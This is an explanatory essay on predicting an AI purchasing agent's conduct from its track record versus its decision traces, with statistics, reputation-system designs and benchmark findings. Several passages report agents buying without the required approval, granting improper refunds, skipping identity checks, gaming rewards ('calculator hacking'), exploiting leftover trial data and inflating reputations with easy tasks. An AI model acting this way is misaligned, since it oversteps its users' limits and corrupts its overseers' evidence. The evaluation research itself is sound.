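# Track records and decision traces as predictors of an AI agent's future conduct

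## What is being predicted, and from what evidence

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as searching a supplier's catalogue, filling in an order form and sending a payment. Anyone who deploys one has to decide how much it may do unsupervised, and that decision depends on a forecast of the agent's conduct. Conduct means how the agent behaves, including whether it keeps to instructions and limits, as distinct from whether it can do the task. The evidence usually available is the agent's track record, which is how its past jobs turned out, and its decision traces, which are step-by-step records of the decisions it made in those jobs. People disagree about which of the two predicts later conduct better, and some doubt that either is enough.

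A hypothetical manufacturer has used an AI purchasing agent to order parts and office equipment for six months. The agent's instructions allow it to place orders of up to $500 on its own. For larger orders, it must show an employee the final price and wait for approval, though the software doesn't enforce this. The purchasing department would like to raise the limit to $5,000, and it has the results of 1,000 past orders and a full record of how the agent handled each one. The scenario is plausible. *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, an October 2026 Fortune article by Umoh, describes a Mastercard payment system for assistants that buy things, such as event tickets, within a budget their owner has set.

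### One run, two scores

The harness is the software around the model (its tools, prompts, memory and control loop). *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, treats any evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the harness and the model working together. So the manufacturer's 1,000 orders are evidence about one particular combination of model and harness. If the vendor replaces the model with a newer one (a model update) or the manufacturer rewrites the prompt, part of the system that produced the evidence is no longer in use.

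A run is one attempt by the agent at one task, from start to finish, which here means one order. The track record is the aggregate of how the runs turned out, such as 960 correct orders out of 1,000, no serious incident, and an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 from the employees who asked for the goods. A decision trace is a record of what the agent saw, wrote and did at each step of a single run. A decision-level measurement is a score computed from individual decisions in the traces. Suppose that 400 of the orders came to more than $500 and so needed confirmation, and that the agent placed 12 of those without waiting for it. The measurement is then 12 in 400, or 3%. The other 600 orders are left out because they didn't need confirmation.

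In one of the twelve runs, an employee asked for 20 monitors. The agent compared three approved suppliers, chose the right model at the lowest price, placed the $3,800 order and then sent the employee a summary of the purchase. The track record counts this run as a success, but the trace shows that the agent committed a breach by ordering without asking first. The summary does not make up for that, at least under the labelling rules of *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, where telling the customer afterwards does not satisfy a requirement to ask first. The manufacturer wants to know what the agent will do with a $5,000 ceiling, and for that purpose the failure to ask may matter more than the successful purchase.

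An agent that buys something when the user asked only for a comparison commits a more serious breach than one that buys on request but skips the final confirmation. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that no attacker provokes, separates the two, and the monitors case is the milder kind. A well-known early example of the more serious kind dates from February 2025, when a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery (the NZ Herald also ran the column). Operator bought a dozen for $13.19, or about $31 with fees and a tip, although OpenAI had meant it to ask before any purchase.

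Successful runs often contain violations, at least in tests. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, and checked every successful run for six kinds of violation, from breaking company policy to making up data. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs, depending on the model and the domain, contained at least one. GPT-5 did most of the judging. The researchers re-checked 150 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 89% of them.

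*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a higher figure for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with procedural violations in 48 of the 58 runs that had a perfect outcome score. Across all the model's runs, most violations consisted of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which broke the test's protocol but did not necessarily change anything for the customer. The usefulness of a decision-level measurement therefore depends on which decisions are counted.

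A trace can also pass an audit when the outcome is bad. Umoh gives the example of an agent that stays within its authorized budget but books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date. An auditor who checked that trace only for spending limits would find no problem, even though the traveller couldn't use the ticket.

Traces can also explain a bad result. In a purchasing task from *Anchor* (2026), the agent worked out that existing stock covered the only order it should accept, but it created a purchase order anyway, remarking that this was "not strictly necessary, but being explicit is important". Six automatic checks failed. The failed checks alone do not show whether the agent had looked at the stock. The trace shows that it had, so the fault calls for a different repair than if it had not looked.

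### What the buyer wants to know

A forecast needs a criterion, the later behaviour or result that someone will check it against. The manufacturer could choose from at least three. One is task success, which means buying the right goods at the right price on the right day. Another is rule-keeping, which covers the spending limit, the list of approved suppliers and the duty to ask. A third is rare serious harm, such as a payment to a fraudster's account or a loop that places the same $5,000 order forty times overnight.

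In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure the frequency and severity of violations separately. Their compliance score is the share of tasks without a violation. They grade the harm in each task with a violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and multiply the average grade by the frequency of violations to get a risk score. They leave this score out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

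Even multiplying frequency by severity hides a difference between agents. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of its runs and one that commits grave violations in 1% both have a risk of 0.01, but I doubt any purchasing manager would treat them as interchangeable.

 

A predictor can therefore serve one criterion and fail another. On τ-bench's retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking, 68% of the time against 61%. When Cao and colleagues disqualified every success that contained a violation, the order flipped, to 16% against 27%. A shop that chose between the two by success rate would have picked the better agent for getting orders done and the worse one for getting them done properly. (The disqualification is blunt, since it treats a trivial misstatement like a forbidden refund, so the size of the drop means less than the change of order.)

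Rare harm is harder to predict because counting past cases doesn't work. If the purchasing agent does something ruinous once in 10,000 orders, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 past orders contain no example of it. Forecasting such an event requires a more frequent behaviour that tends to go with it. Skipped confirmations might be one, but that would need to be tested.

### Four kinds of evidence about a person

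Personality psychologists infer what someone is like from incomplete clues. *Personality Data*, a chapter of David Funder's textbook (W. W. Norton), sorts these clues into four kinds. Self-reports are people's answers to a psychologist's questions about themselves. Informant reports come from acquaintances. Life outcomes are verifiable facts such as grades, dismissals and hospital stays, which Funder calls the residue of personality. Behavioural observations record what a person does in daily life or in a laboratory. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to AI agents.

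A track record consists mostly of outcomes, and a decision trace mostly of observed behaviour. But a track record can also include informant reports, such as the employees' rating of 4.6 out of 5, and traces contain a good deal of self-report, because agents describe what they are doing as they work. Operator's total of $19.68 for the eggs is one such self-report. In the flight-booking example in Anthropic's guide, the agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An auditor therefore has reason to trust the logged actions in a trace more than the commentary around them.

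Funder's account of the strengths and weaknesses of outcome data applies fairly well to AI agents. Outcomes are verifiable and are often what one wants to predict, but they have many causes. Conscientious people can lose their jobs in a recession, and a correct warehouse order can go wrong because the supplier packs the wrong box. This limits how well anyone can predict outcomes from facts about the agent, however good those facts are.

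Behaviour is more direct evidence about an agent, but with human subjects its main drawback is that it is expensive to collect. Software routinely logs every step, which removes most of that expense, though the behaviour still has to be interpreted. A purchasing agent that asks for the same confirmation three times may be cautious, or it may have lost track of the first answer.

Psychologists can also stage a situation instead of waiting for it to happen. In one experiment, smoke enters the room while the participant fills in a form. The nearest equivalent for agents is replay, which means putting an agent, often a new version, back at a recorded decision point and sampling what it does next. For example, the manufacturer could return its agent to the moment before the monitor order a hundred times and count how often it waits.

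### How to score a forecast

Researchers who study hiring use the validity coefficient, the correlation between a predictor and an outcome measured later, which runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Suppose the manufacturer compares twenty agents and finds a coefficient of 0.5 between confirmation rates in spring and rule-keeping in autumn. If an agent's confirmation rate in spring was one standard deviation above average, a straight-line forecast would put its rule-keeping in autumn half a standard deviation above average.

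When the criterion is a yes or no, such as whether an order fails, the usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5. A score of 0.8 means the predictor orders 80% of such pairs correctly.

AUROC depends heavily on which pairs of failed and successful runs are compared. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show this in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* with two programming tasks. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in each run and gives every attempt at the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task a risk of 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs, of which the predictor orders 81 correctly and one wrongly. The other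 18 are ties, which count half each, so its AUROC is a high 0.900. Within either task, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.500.

For the purchasing agent, such a predictor could help identify the kinds of order a human should check, such as custom parts from new suppliers, but it wouldn't help decide whether to halt a particular order halfway through.

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecast gave 100 of the manufacturer's orders a 90% chance of going right and only 75 did, it was overconfident by 15 percentage points. A predictor can be well calibrated but rank poorly. The one in the programming example is perfectly calibrated on those twenty runs, yet it cannot distinguish one attempt at a task from another. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score to capture both calibration and ranking. The score averages the squared gap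 between forecast and result. For a forecast of 0.9, the squared gap is 0.01 when the order goes right and 0.81 when it goes wrong.

The ratio of the predicted rate to the actual one is often the most informative measure of error for rare events. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's unreleased models answer real past conversations, measured how often they misbehaved, and compared those rates with what happened after release. Their worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of gaming the reward that models receive in training. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, an error of about 21 times. The difference is only about 0.03 percentage points, but it means that a company expecting two incidents would get about 35.

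The same study shows why correlation alone is not enough. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Yet most forecasts were only within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, and the one for calculator hacking was much further off. Correlation can be high despite such errors, because a forecaster whose every estimate is three times too low still gets a perfect correlation. That error may do no harm when choosing the safer of two agents, but it could badly mislead someone deciding whether the expected losses under a $5,000 limit are acceptable.

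One position is that the manufacturer should base its decision on the 960 correct orders, because it pays for results and a long series of them evens out luck. Another is that the 12 skipped confirmations are the better guide, because a bad habit can show in an agent's decisions long before it costs anyone money. A third, sceptical position is that neither figure justifies the new limit, because both come from past orders under one model and one set of rules, and the agent may behave differently once either changes.

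## The case for judging an agent by its track record

For people who favour track records, the 960 correct orders are direct evidence of what the manufacturer is paying for. Counting them involves no guess about which of the agent's habits matter, and it needs no theory of good process. In its guide to testing agents, Anthropic advises against demanding a fixed sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate. On one simulated flight-booking problem, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. It failed the test as written but got the customer a better result. (The airline might have scored it differently.)

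Results are also easy to compare. Two vendors' purchasing agents may log their steps in incompatible formats, and a vendor may refuse to disclose its logs, but anyone can check whether the right computer monitors arrived. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) classify outcome checks as lightweight and step-by-step monitoring as intensive. They add that buyers of proprietary or third-party agents often see only the inputs and outputs.

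The same three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, describe reputation as a predictive signal drawn from a verified history of an agent's actions. They propose "graduated authority", under which low-trust agents face transaction caps and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. Raising the purchasing agent's spending limit after six good months would be an example. A damaged reputation also reduces future earnings, which gives the agent's owner, who collects them, an incentive to keep the agent reliable. But the owner may one day decide to exploit a good reputation for profit. Tomašev and colleagues would not rely on results alone. The history they propose includes whether the agent kept to its constraints, and they suggest adding scores for how it worked.

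Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, list trust and reputation among the things current AI agents lack and call them critical for long-term collaboration. But they warn that an agent's past results don't guarantee future ones. An agent that books a sensible flight home from a conference may, the next time, pick one that leaves on the morning of the conference's last day because it is on sale. A defender of track records can accept this example, because a failure rate measures variation between runs, provided there are enough runs.

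### Estimating a failure rate

Suppose that each order fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a particular sequence of n orders with k failures is then p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). The buyer also has some opinion about p before seeing any orders. A convenient way to express it is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, and the product is another Beta distribution, with k added to a and n − k added to b. Its mean is the estimated failure rate:

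(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The starting values a and b therefore work like imaginary failures and successes that the buyer adds to the real ones. If the buyer sets both to 1, they start by treating every failure rate as equally likely. The manufacturer's 40 failures in 1,000 orders then give an estimated failure rate of 41/1,002, or 4.1%, with a 95% range of about 3.0% to 5.4%.

The imaginary orders matter most for newcomers, whose short records mean that the choice of starting values can decide the ranking. A new agent with ten correct orders and no failures has a raw failure rate of zero, but the formula gives 1/12, or 8.3%. It would need 23 orders without a failure to rank ahead of the manufacturer's current agent. A buyer who knows that agents in this market typically fail about 5% of the time might start instead from a = 1 and b = 19. After ten orders, the newcomer's estimate is then 3.3%,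 against 4.0% for the current agent, and the newcomer ranks first.

Old evidence may also deserve less weight than new. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated gig market, AI-Work, that discounts it. The market keeps two running totals for each agent, r for good performance and s for bad. When a job receives a quality score y between 0 and 1, both totals shrink by a forgetting factor λ before the new evidence goes in:

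r becomes λr + y, and s becomes λs + (1 − y)

Reputation = (r + W × base rate) / (r + s + W)

The base rate is a typical score in that market, and W is the number of imaginary jobs that a newcomer starts with.

Each new job adds 1 to r + s, and the weight of every earlier job is multiplied by λ, so r + s can never exceed 1 + λ + λ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − λ). Even the longest record therefore carries the weight of at most 100 new jobs when λ is 0.99, and fewer than seven when λ is 0.85, the value in one of the AI-Work simulations.

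Suppose 30 of the manufacturer's 40 failures came in the first 500 orders and the other ten were spread evenly over the last 500. The plain failure rate is 4%. With λ at 0.99, the first 500 orders keep less than 1% of the total weight, and the rate falls to about 2%. The weighted rate is a better guide if the agent has improved, but a noisier one if the early failures were bad luck.

### What a clean record supports

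The manufacturer's agent has had no serious incident in 1,000 orders. For serious incidents, a buyer usually wants to know how high the true rate could still be. If each order carries a probability p of an incident, the chance of n clean orders in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Thus 300 clean runs support a claim of "under 1%", and 3,000 support "under 0.1%".

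The manufacturer's bound is 0.3%, so at its present rate of 2,000 orders a year, its clean record is still compatible with six serious incidents a year. A single incident in n runs would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. An agent with one incident in 300 runs would have a bound of about 1.6%, and would need about 475 runs in total, with no further incidents, to bring it back to 1%. Discounting old evidence so fast that a record never counts for more than 100 runs would keep the bound from falling much below 3%, however long the clean record.

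The rule also requires independent runs. Anthropic warns that trials are not independent if they fail for the same reason, such as too little memory on the test machine. Shared conditions can also make an agent look better than it is. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left by earlier trials. Similarly, if 300 clean purchase orders came in 30 batches of ten near-identical orders, and all ten orders in a batch would have had the same outcome, then n is 30 and the bound is about 10%.

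### Easy jobs and hard jobs

An overall success rate depends on which jobs the agent received. Two hypothetical agents have each done 1,000 jobs:

| | Easy jobs | Hard jobs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 882 of 900 (98%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 94.2% |
| Agent B | 198 of 200 (99%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 75.8% |

B is better at both easy and hard jobs, but A leads by more than 18 percentage points overall because it did mostly easy ones. This is Simpson's paradox. A buyer whose work was half easy and half hard could expect 79% from A and 84.5% from B. Owners can also produce this effect on purpose. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

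Real coding agents show a weaker version of this pattern. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined 7,156 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from five agents. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of the documentation changes but only 66.1% of the new features. OpenAI's Codex had a higher overall acceptance rate than Cognition AI's agent Devin, at 77.9% against 61.6%. For changes to software tests, though, Devin had the higher rate, at 64.7% against 59.6%.

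That reversal was not statistically significant in the study, so it may be due to chance, and on bug fixes Codex was far ahead, by 83.0% to 45.6%. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found Codex ahead in most categories. The type of job does matter. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which covers 33,596 pull requests, reports that maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes and 55% of performance improvements. But nothing as drastic as the A and B example has turned up among these agents, and someone who had chosen Codex on its overall rate would have done reasonably well.

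To deal with the problem of task mix, defenders propose recording outcomes separately for each type of job and weighting them by the buyer's own mix. This works, but each record then contains fewer runs. An agent's 3,000 clean runs support an overall failure rate of "under 0.1%", but if they divide equally among ten types of job, they support only "under 1%" for any one type. Pinna and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they compared pairs of agents on particular types of job. Only six of their 64 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Claude Code had the best rate for documentation, 92.3%, but that was 12 pull requests out of 13. With equal starting values, the Beta formula gives a 95% range of 66% to 98%.

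A compromise is to let an agent's results on one type of job count a little towards related types. Xia and Wang (2026) tested this in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, using a simulation with 12 agents and four skills. They measured how far the chosen agent's true success rate fell short of the best available agent's. When agents differed widely and had only one recorded run per skill, counting results from related skills cut the average shortfall from 17.6 percentage points to 10.7. The benefit disappeared as runs accumulated, and counting results from unrelated skills did slight harm.

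They also analysed the published results of 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in payment, music and other apps. Choosing the best agent for each app would have given a success rate of 54.2%, against 48.8% for always using the best agent overall. The true gain is probably smaller, because they chose each app's best agent using the same tasks on which they scored it. Lucky results therefore inflate the gain, and the method could not have shown a loss.

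Borrowing also makes fraud easier. Under Xia and Wang's formula, an agent with one perfect run at note-taking and no phone tasks gets a perfect estimate for phone tasks, because the formula has no other evidence to average in. They tried four defences, and the only one that stopped the attack was to refuse any borrowing until the agent has at least one real run at the task in question. Imaginary runs of the kind in the Beta formula would also weaken the attack. If an agent starts with one imaginary run at a base rate of 50%, and a borrowed success counts for a tenth of a real one, a single faked run raises the estimate only to 55%, but 24 faked runs would still raise it to 85%.

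### How proposed reputation systems use the record

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a marketplace for software agents based on separate records. Each completed job produces an entry that lists the agent, the task, the method of checking, the result, the strength of the check, the time and any later dispute. Checks are ranked by strength. In the paper's example, scanning the code without running it is the weakest check, automated tests are stronger, and review by an expert who tries to break the code is the strongest.

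The entries feed a set of "reputation cards", one for each type of work, and strong or recent evidence counts for more. A "policy engine" then uses the relevant card to decide which agent gets a job, how much access it has and how closely to check its work. Agents also put down collateral and can lose part of it for poor performance.

In AgentReputation's worked example, agent α has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, confirmed by automated tests, and ten security audits checked only by scanners. Agent β has done 50 debugging jobs at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, which experts reviewed by hand. A client needs a security audit of a financial contract that controls $10 million. A single overall score would probably rank α higher. AgentReputation leaves out both agents' debugging records and ranks β higher, because β has done more audits and they were better checked. The system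 either rejects α or requires a larger deposit from it.

The preference for β is sensible, but 30 audits are little evidence for a $10 million decision. By the Beta formula, with equal starting values, β's true success rate could be from about 68% to 93%. A ranking of checks also doesn't settle how many scans are worth one expert review, which Chishti and colleagues list as an open problem. They have not built or tested the system. Their rule that success at debugging is no evidence of skill at security auditing is also an assumption, and it may be too strict. On AppWorld, Xia and Wang found an average correlation of 0.79 between agents' success rates in different apps, although debugging and auditing may have less in common than two consumer apps.

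The coding data support the idea of recording how strictly someone checked the work. Copilot's pull requests received an average of 4.94 reviews each and Codex's received 1.39, so lighter review may explain part of Codex's higher acceptance rate.

Other proposals vary the formula. *TrustFlow* (2026) gives each agent a score for each topic. *DART* (2026) updates a long-term score from the latest performance and the cumulative failure rate, then uses that score to allocate the next round of tasks.

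AI-Work shows, in simulation, how much money a reputation might be worth. Its standard scoring rule gives reputation a weight of 0.6 and price a weight of 0.4, so an agent with a reputation of 0.9 can charge about 84% more than one with 0.6 and still score equally. But reputation alone was a weaker incentive than pay that depended on quality. Agents invested less in training when they received a flat fee and good work could benefit them only through reputation. A good reputation also didn't guarantee business. A simple fixed strategy earned almost the same average reputation as the most successful language model but won only 5% of the market, compared with the model's 15%, largely because the model bid much lower.

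### What agent registries hold now

One public registry already operates on a large scale. In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed a standard that would let people and agents choose agents from other organisations without an existing relationship. The standard uses blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single operator controls, to store agents' identities and clients' feedback. They expected separate services to turn the feedback into scores.

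*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and listed a service. The registry has no standard score. It returns a plain average of the ratings the enquirer selects, and the ratings mix marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and dollar revenues. The software accepts almost any number, so a single rating of about −155,000 could reduce the most-rated agent's average, which was 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, to zero.

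Between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings also carried neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task, so nothing links them to real work. Owners cannot rate an agent from the account that owns it, but they can open another account, and a rating on the cheapest of the three blockchains costs about a quarter of a cent. Xiong and colleagues flagged groups of reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. When they removed those reviewers' ratings, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no ratings left. A shared source of funds doesn't prove collusion, but the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents.

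The registry has grown since then, with little sign of broader feedback. Around the start of December 2026, ASPERN's *rating changes*, a page from a service that tracks these blockchains, counted about 2.36 million registrations. Ten accounts had written 34% of the 911,582 ratings it covered, and 92% of rated agents had exactly one rater. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a separate project, whose draft specification lets a client check that an agent belongs to a particular web domain. This would help attach a record to the right agent but doesn't supply the record.

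These faults weaken public ratings by strangers much more than a buyer's own records. Even honest raters can skew a public record, as they have on eBay, but the manufacturer knows that all 1,000 of its orders took place and which 40 went wrong. For buyers without such a history, Xiong and colleagues recommend that registries require every rating to refer to a verifiable payment or task, or at least show how many ratings do.

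## The case for measuring individual decisions

The manufacturer's track record reduces each order to one result, right or wrong. People who favour decision traces object that this discards most of the evidence. To fill one order, the agent may check the stock, compare suppliers, read a price, work out whether it needs approval and report back, and each choice is some evidence of how it behaves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that nobody should rely on an agent's scores without also examining its logs. They give the example of two coding agents that both score zero on a task, one because it made a minor syntax error and the other because it did something dangerous, deleting an entire branch of the code.

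A good result can also hide a bad decision. The unapproved order for monitors cost nothing extra because the employee did want 20. If the employee had typed 20 but meant 2, the same decision would have wasted $3,420 of the $3,800.

Risky choices are also much more common than the harms they sometimes cause. Suppose that one skipped confirmation in 50 leads to a ruinous purchase. The agent's 12 skipped confirmations would then have a 78% chance of causing no such purchase, leaving no sign of harm in its record. But 12 skips in 400 are enough to estimate that the agent skips between about 1.7% and 5.2% of confirmations. A rival agent that skipped only 1% would have about four skips, visibly fewer than 12. The expected number of ruinous purchases would be 0.24 for the first agent and 0.08 for the rival, too few for a buyer to tell them apart.

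Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean test result provides. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model misbehaves at a certain rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, then 458 clean trials shift the odds tenfold towards the lower one. If it is 0.1%, the same shift takes about 4,600. Kaur points out that a stricter scoring rule, which also counts borderline behaviour, raises the rate and can make it detectable in a test of practical size. Counting skipped confirmations instead of ruined orders has the same effect, though no one has yet tested whether the two are linked.

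Current models still sometimes break rules while achieving the required outcomes. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests agents on 47 simulated cases based on the real work of patient advocates, who help people get care that a clinician has recommended. In one case, the agent must find out which insurer pays for a walker and then order it, but needs the patient's permission before acting. Software checks every action as the agent takes it, without relying on another model's judgement. Across 14 models, 921 of 1,974 runs reached all the required outcomes, and 254 of those (28%) broke at least one rule. Most permission failures concerned the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but each did so without breaking any rules in 52.5% of its runs.

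Traces can also show what kind of pressure an agent gives in to. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues found that two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, were about equally good at solving a task five times out of five. But on 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline whose customers argue more than the simulated ones would probably see the two agents' results diverge, despite their similar success rates on the benchmark.

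### From a trace to a rate

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn logs into measurements. For the purchasing agent, the first step would be to divide each trace into decisions. A natural unit is each point where the agent commits money, together with the messages that bear on it. A smaller unit can leave out the approval that an employee gave ten steps earlier, but if the unit is too large, an automatic labeller may overlook something in the middle of a long transcript.

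The next step is to define the behaviour. "Careless purchasing" is too vague to label. "Placed an order above $500 without an employee's approval of the final price" is much better, though it still needs a rule for when an employee approves $3,700 and the price then rises to $3,800. The definition should also separate what the agent did from what it wrote, as Cao and colleagues do by scoring breaches of policy separately from false statements about policy. It should also measure something on which agents differ. All three models in the study by Cao and colleagues had perfect scores for tone, protecting personal data and matching the customer to the right account, so those measures could not help anyone choose between the models.

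Testers then label the behaviour. A few lines of code can compare an order's price with the log of approvals. Other behaviour needs judgement, and testers usually give that job to a second language model with a written rubric. Simple word searches tend to miss relevant cases. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals in transcripts of hacking exercises by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and missed many that were worded differently. They recommend that the rubric include examples of what does and doesn't count. They also recommend that the labelling model explain its verdict before giving it and cite the relevant lines, because such models sometimes report content that isn't there.

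The manufacturer gets its rate of 12 in 400 by aggregating the labels. It could also calculate a separate rate for orders of, say, $3,000 to $5,000, which the new limit would leave to the agent.

Finally, people label a sample of the same decisions without seeing the automatic verdicts. The sample must include decisions the automatic labeller did not flag, because checking only flagged ones reveals false alarms but not misses. Kirgis and colleagues add that the standard of proof depends on the purpose. Someone looking for incidents such as a deleted database can check every alarm by hand and should worry mainly about misses, whereas estimating a rate requires knowing how often each kind of error occurs.

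### Rules from the agent's own instructions

AgentPex, the tool described in *Willful Disobedience*, automates defining behaviour. A language model reads the agent's instructions and tool descriptions and extracts the rules they state explicitly. These cover what the agent may write, the order in which it must act, which tool calls may not follow one another, and what inputs each tool accepts. The model also derives an expected plan and final state from the user's request. For one airline agent, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its actions. A language model then scores the trace from 0 to 100 against each set of rules. The overall score is a weighted average capped at the lowest score on a critical set, so valid tool inputs can't make up for a failed plan.

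The researchers ran AgentPex on 424 traces from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In one, a customer suspected that some of her seven flight bookings were duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two and received full marks on the benchmark, but it scored 85 on AgentPex. It had remarked that the new itinerary "makes more sense", although its instructions forbade subjective comments, and it had written to the customer while calling tools. It had also never checked that the cancellations went through. Only the missing check seems likely to hurt a customer, since a cancellation can fail without an error message.

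Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had similar success rates, between 37% and 42%, but their mistakes differed. Claude most often failed to re-check its work, with 30 instances. Only o4-mini changed customers' accounts without verifying who they were, which it did seven times in 140 traces. A company worried about fraud would learn more from those seven instances than from the small gap in success rates.

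Human annotators reviewed only 15 of AgentPex's verdicts on what agents wrote. Thirteen of those verdicts reported violations, and the annotators upheld all 13. With only two clean verdicts in the sample, the check gives almost no information about how often AgentPex misses violations. AgentPex can also count one mistake twice if the model has filed the same instruction under two sets of rules. But scoring a trace cost about two cents, so the manufacturer could score all 1,000 orders for about $19, plus a small one-off cost for extracting the rules.

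### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues look beyond rule-breaking and divide reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how frequent and severe its violations are.

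The twelve measures are designed to be separate from capability. Consistency of outcomes, for example, is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts at a task. An agent that solves a task in all five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. An agent that succeeds in three of five attempts scores 0.04.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks for general assistants. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The newest models broke far fewer rules and gave better-calibrated confidence estimates, but their outcomes still varied from one attempt to the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many agents handled tool failures well but had trouble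 when the researchers only reworded the instructions.

This is good evidence that a success rate leaves out information a buyer needs, but only part of it supports using traces. Anyone can measure the consistency of outcomes, or the effect of rewording, by running the agent repeatedly and counting successes. Traces are needed for the safety scores and for comparing the agent's paths. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different sequence, which may not matter for a purchasing agent. It is harmless if the agent compares supplier B before supplier A, but it is a breach if the agent buys before asking permission.

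### Many decisions, fewer observations

A hundred runs with 34 decisions each produce 3,400 labels, which looks like a large sample. But decisions within a run resemble one another. An agent that misreads its spending limit at the start will probably apply the wrong limit to every purchase that follows. If there are n runs of m decisions, and ρ is the correlation between decisions in the same run, the effective sample size is

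nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.3, the 3,400 decisions give about as much information as 312 independent ones (3,400/10.9). Survey statisticians call the 10.9 the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to texts by the same author and defines ρ as the share of total variance that lies between groups. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, here 3.3. For a breach rate of 3%, the margin is about ±1.9 percentage points, compared with ±0.6 if all 3,400 decisions were independent.

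Lengthening the runs barely increases the effective sample, which can never exceed n/ρ (333 in this example) however large m becomes. Adding runs helps a good deal more, and spreading the same 3,400 decisions over 200 runs would give an effective sample of about 586. The manufacturer's 400 confirmation decisions came from 400 separate orders, so they don't have this particular problem, although orders from the same employee or supplier may still resemble one another.

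Repeated runs of one task, like batches of near-identical orders, are not independent observations. Each model in BABA-Bench attempted every case three times, so Vasudevan and colleagues based their margins of error on the 47 cases rather than the 141 runs per model. The 95% intervals were typically 22 percentage points wide, and the best model was not significantly better than the next five.

### When the labels are wrong

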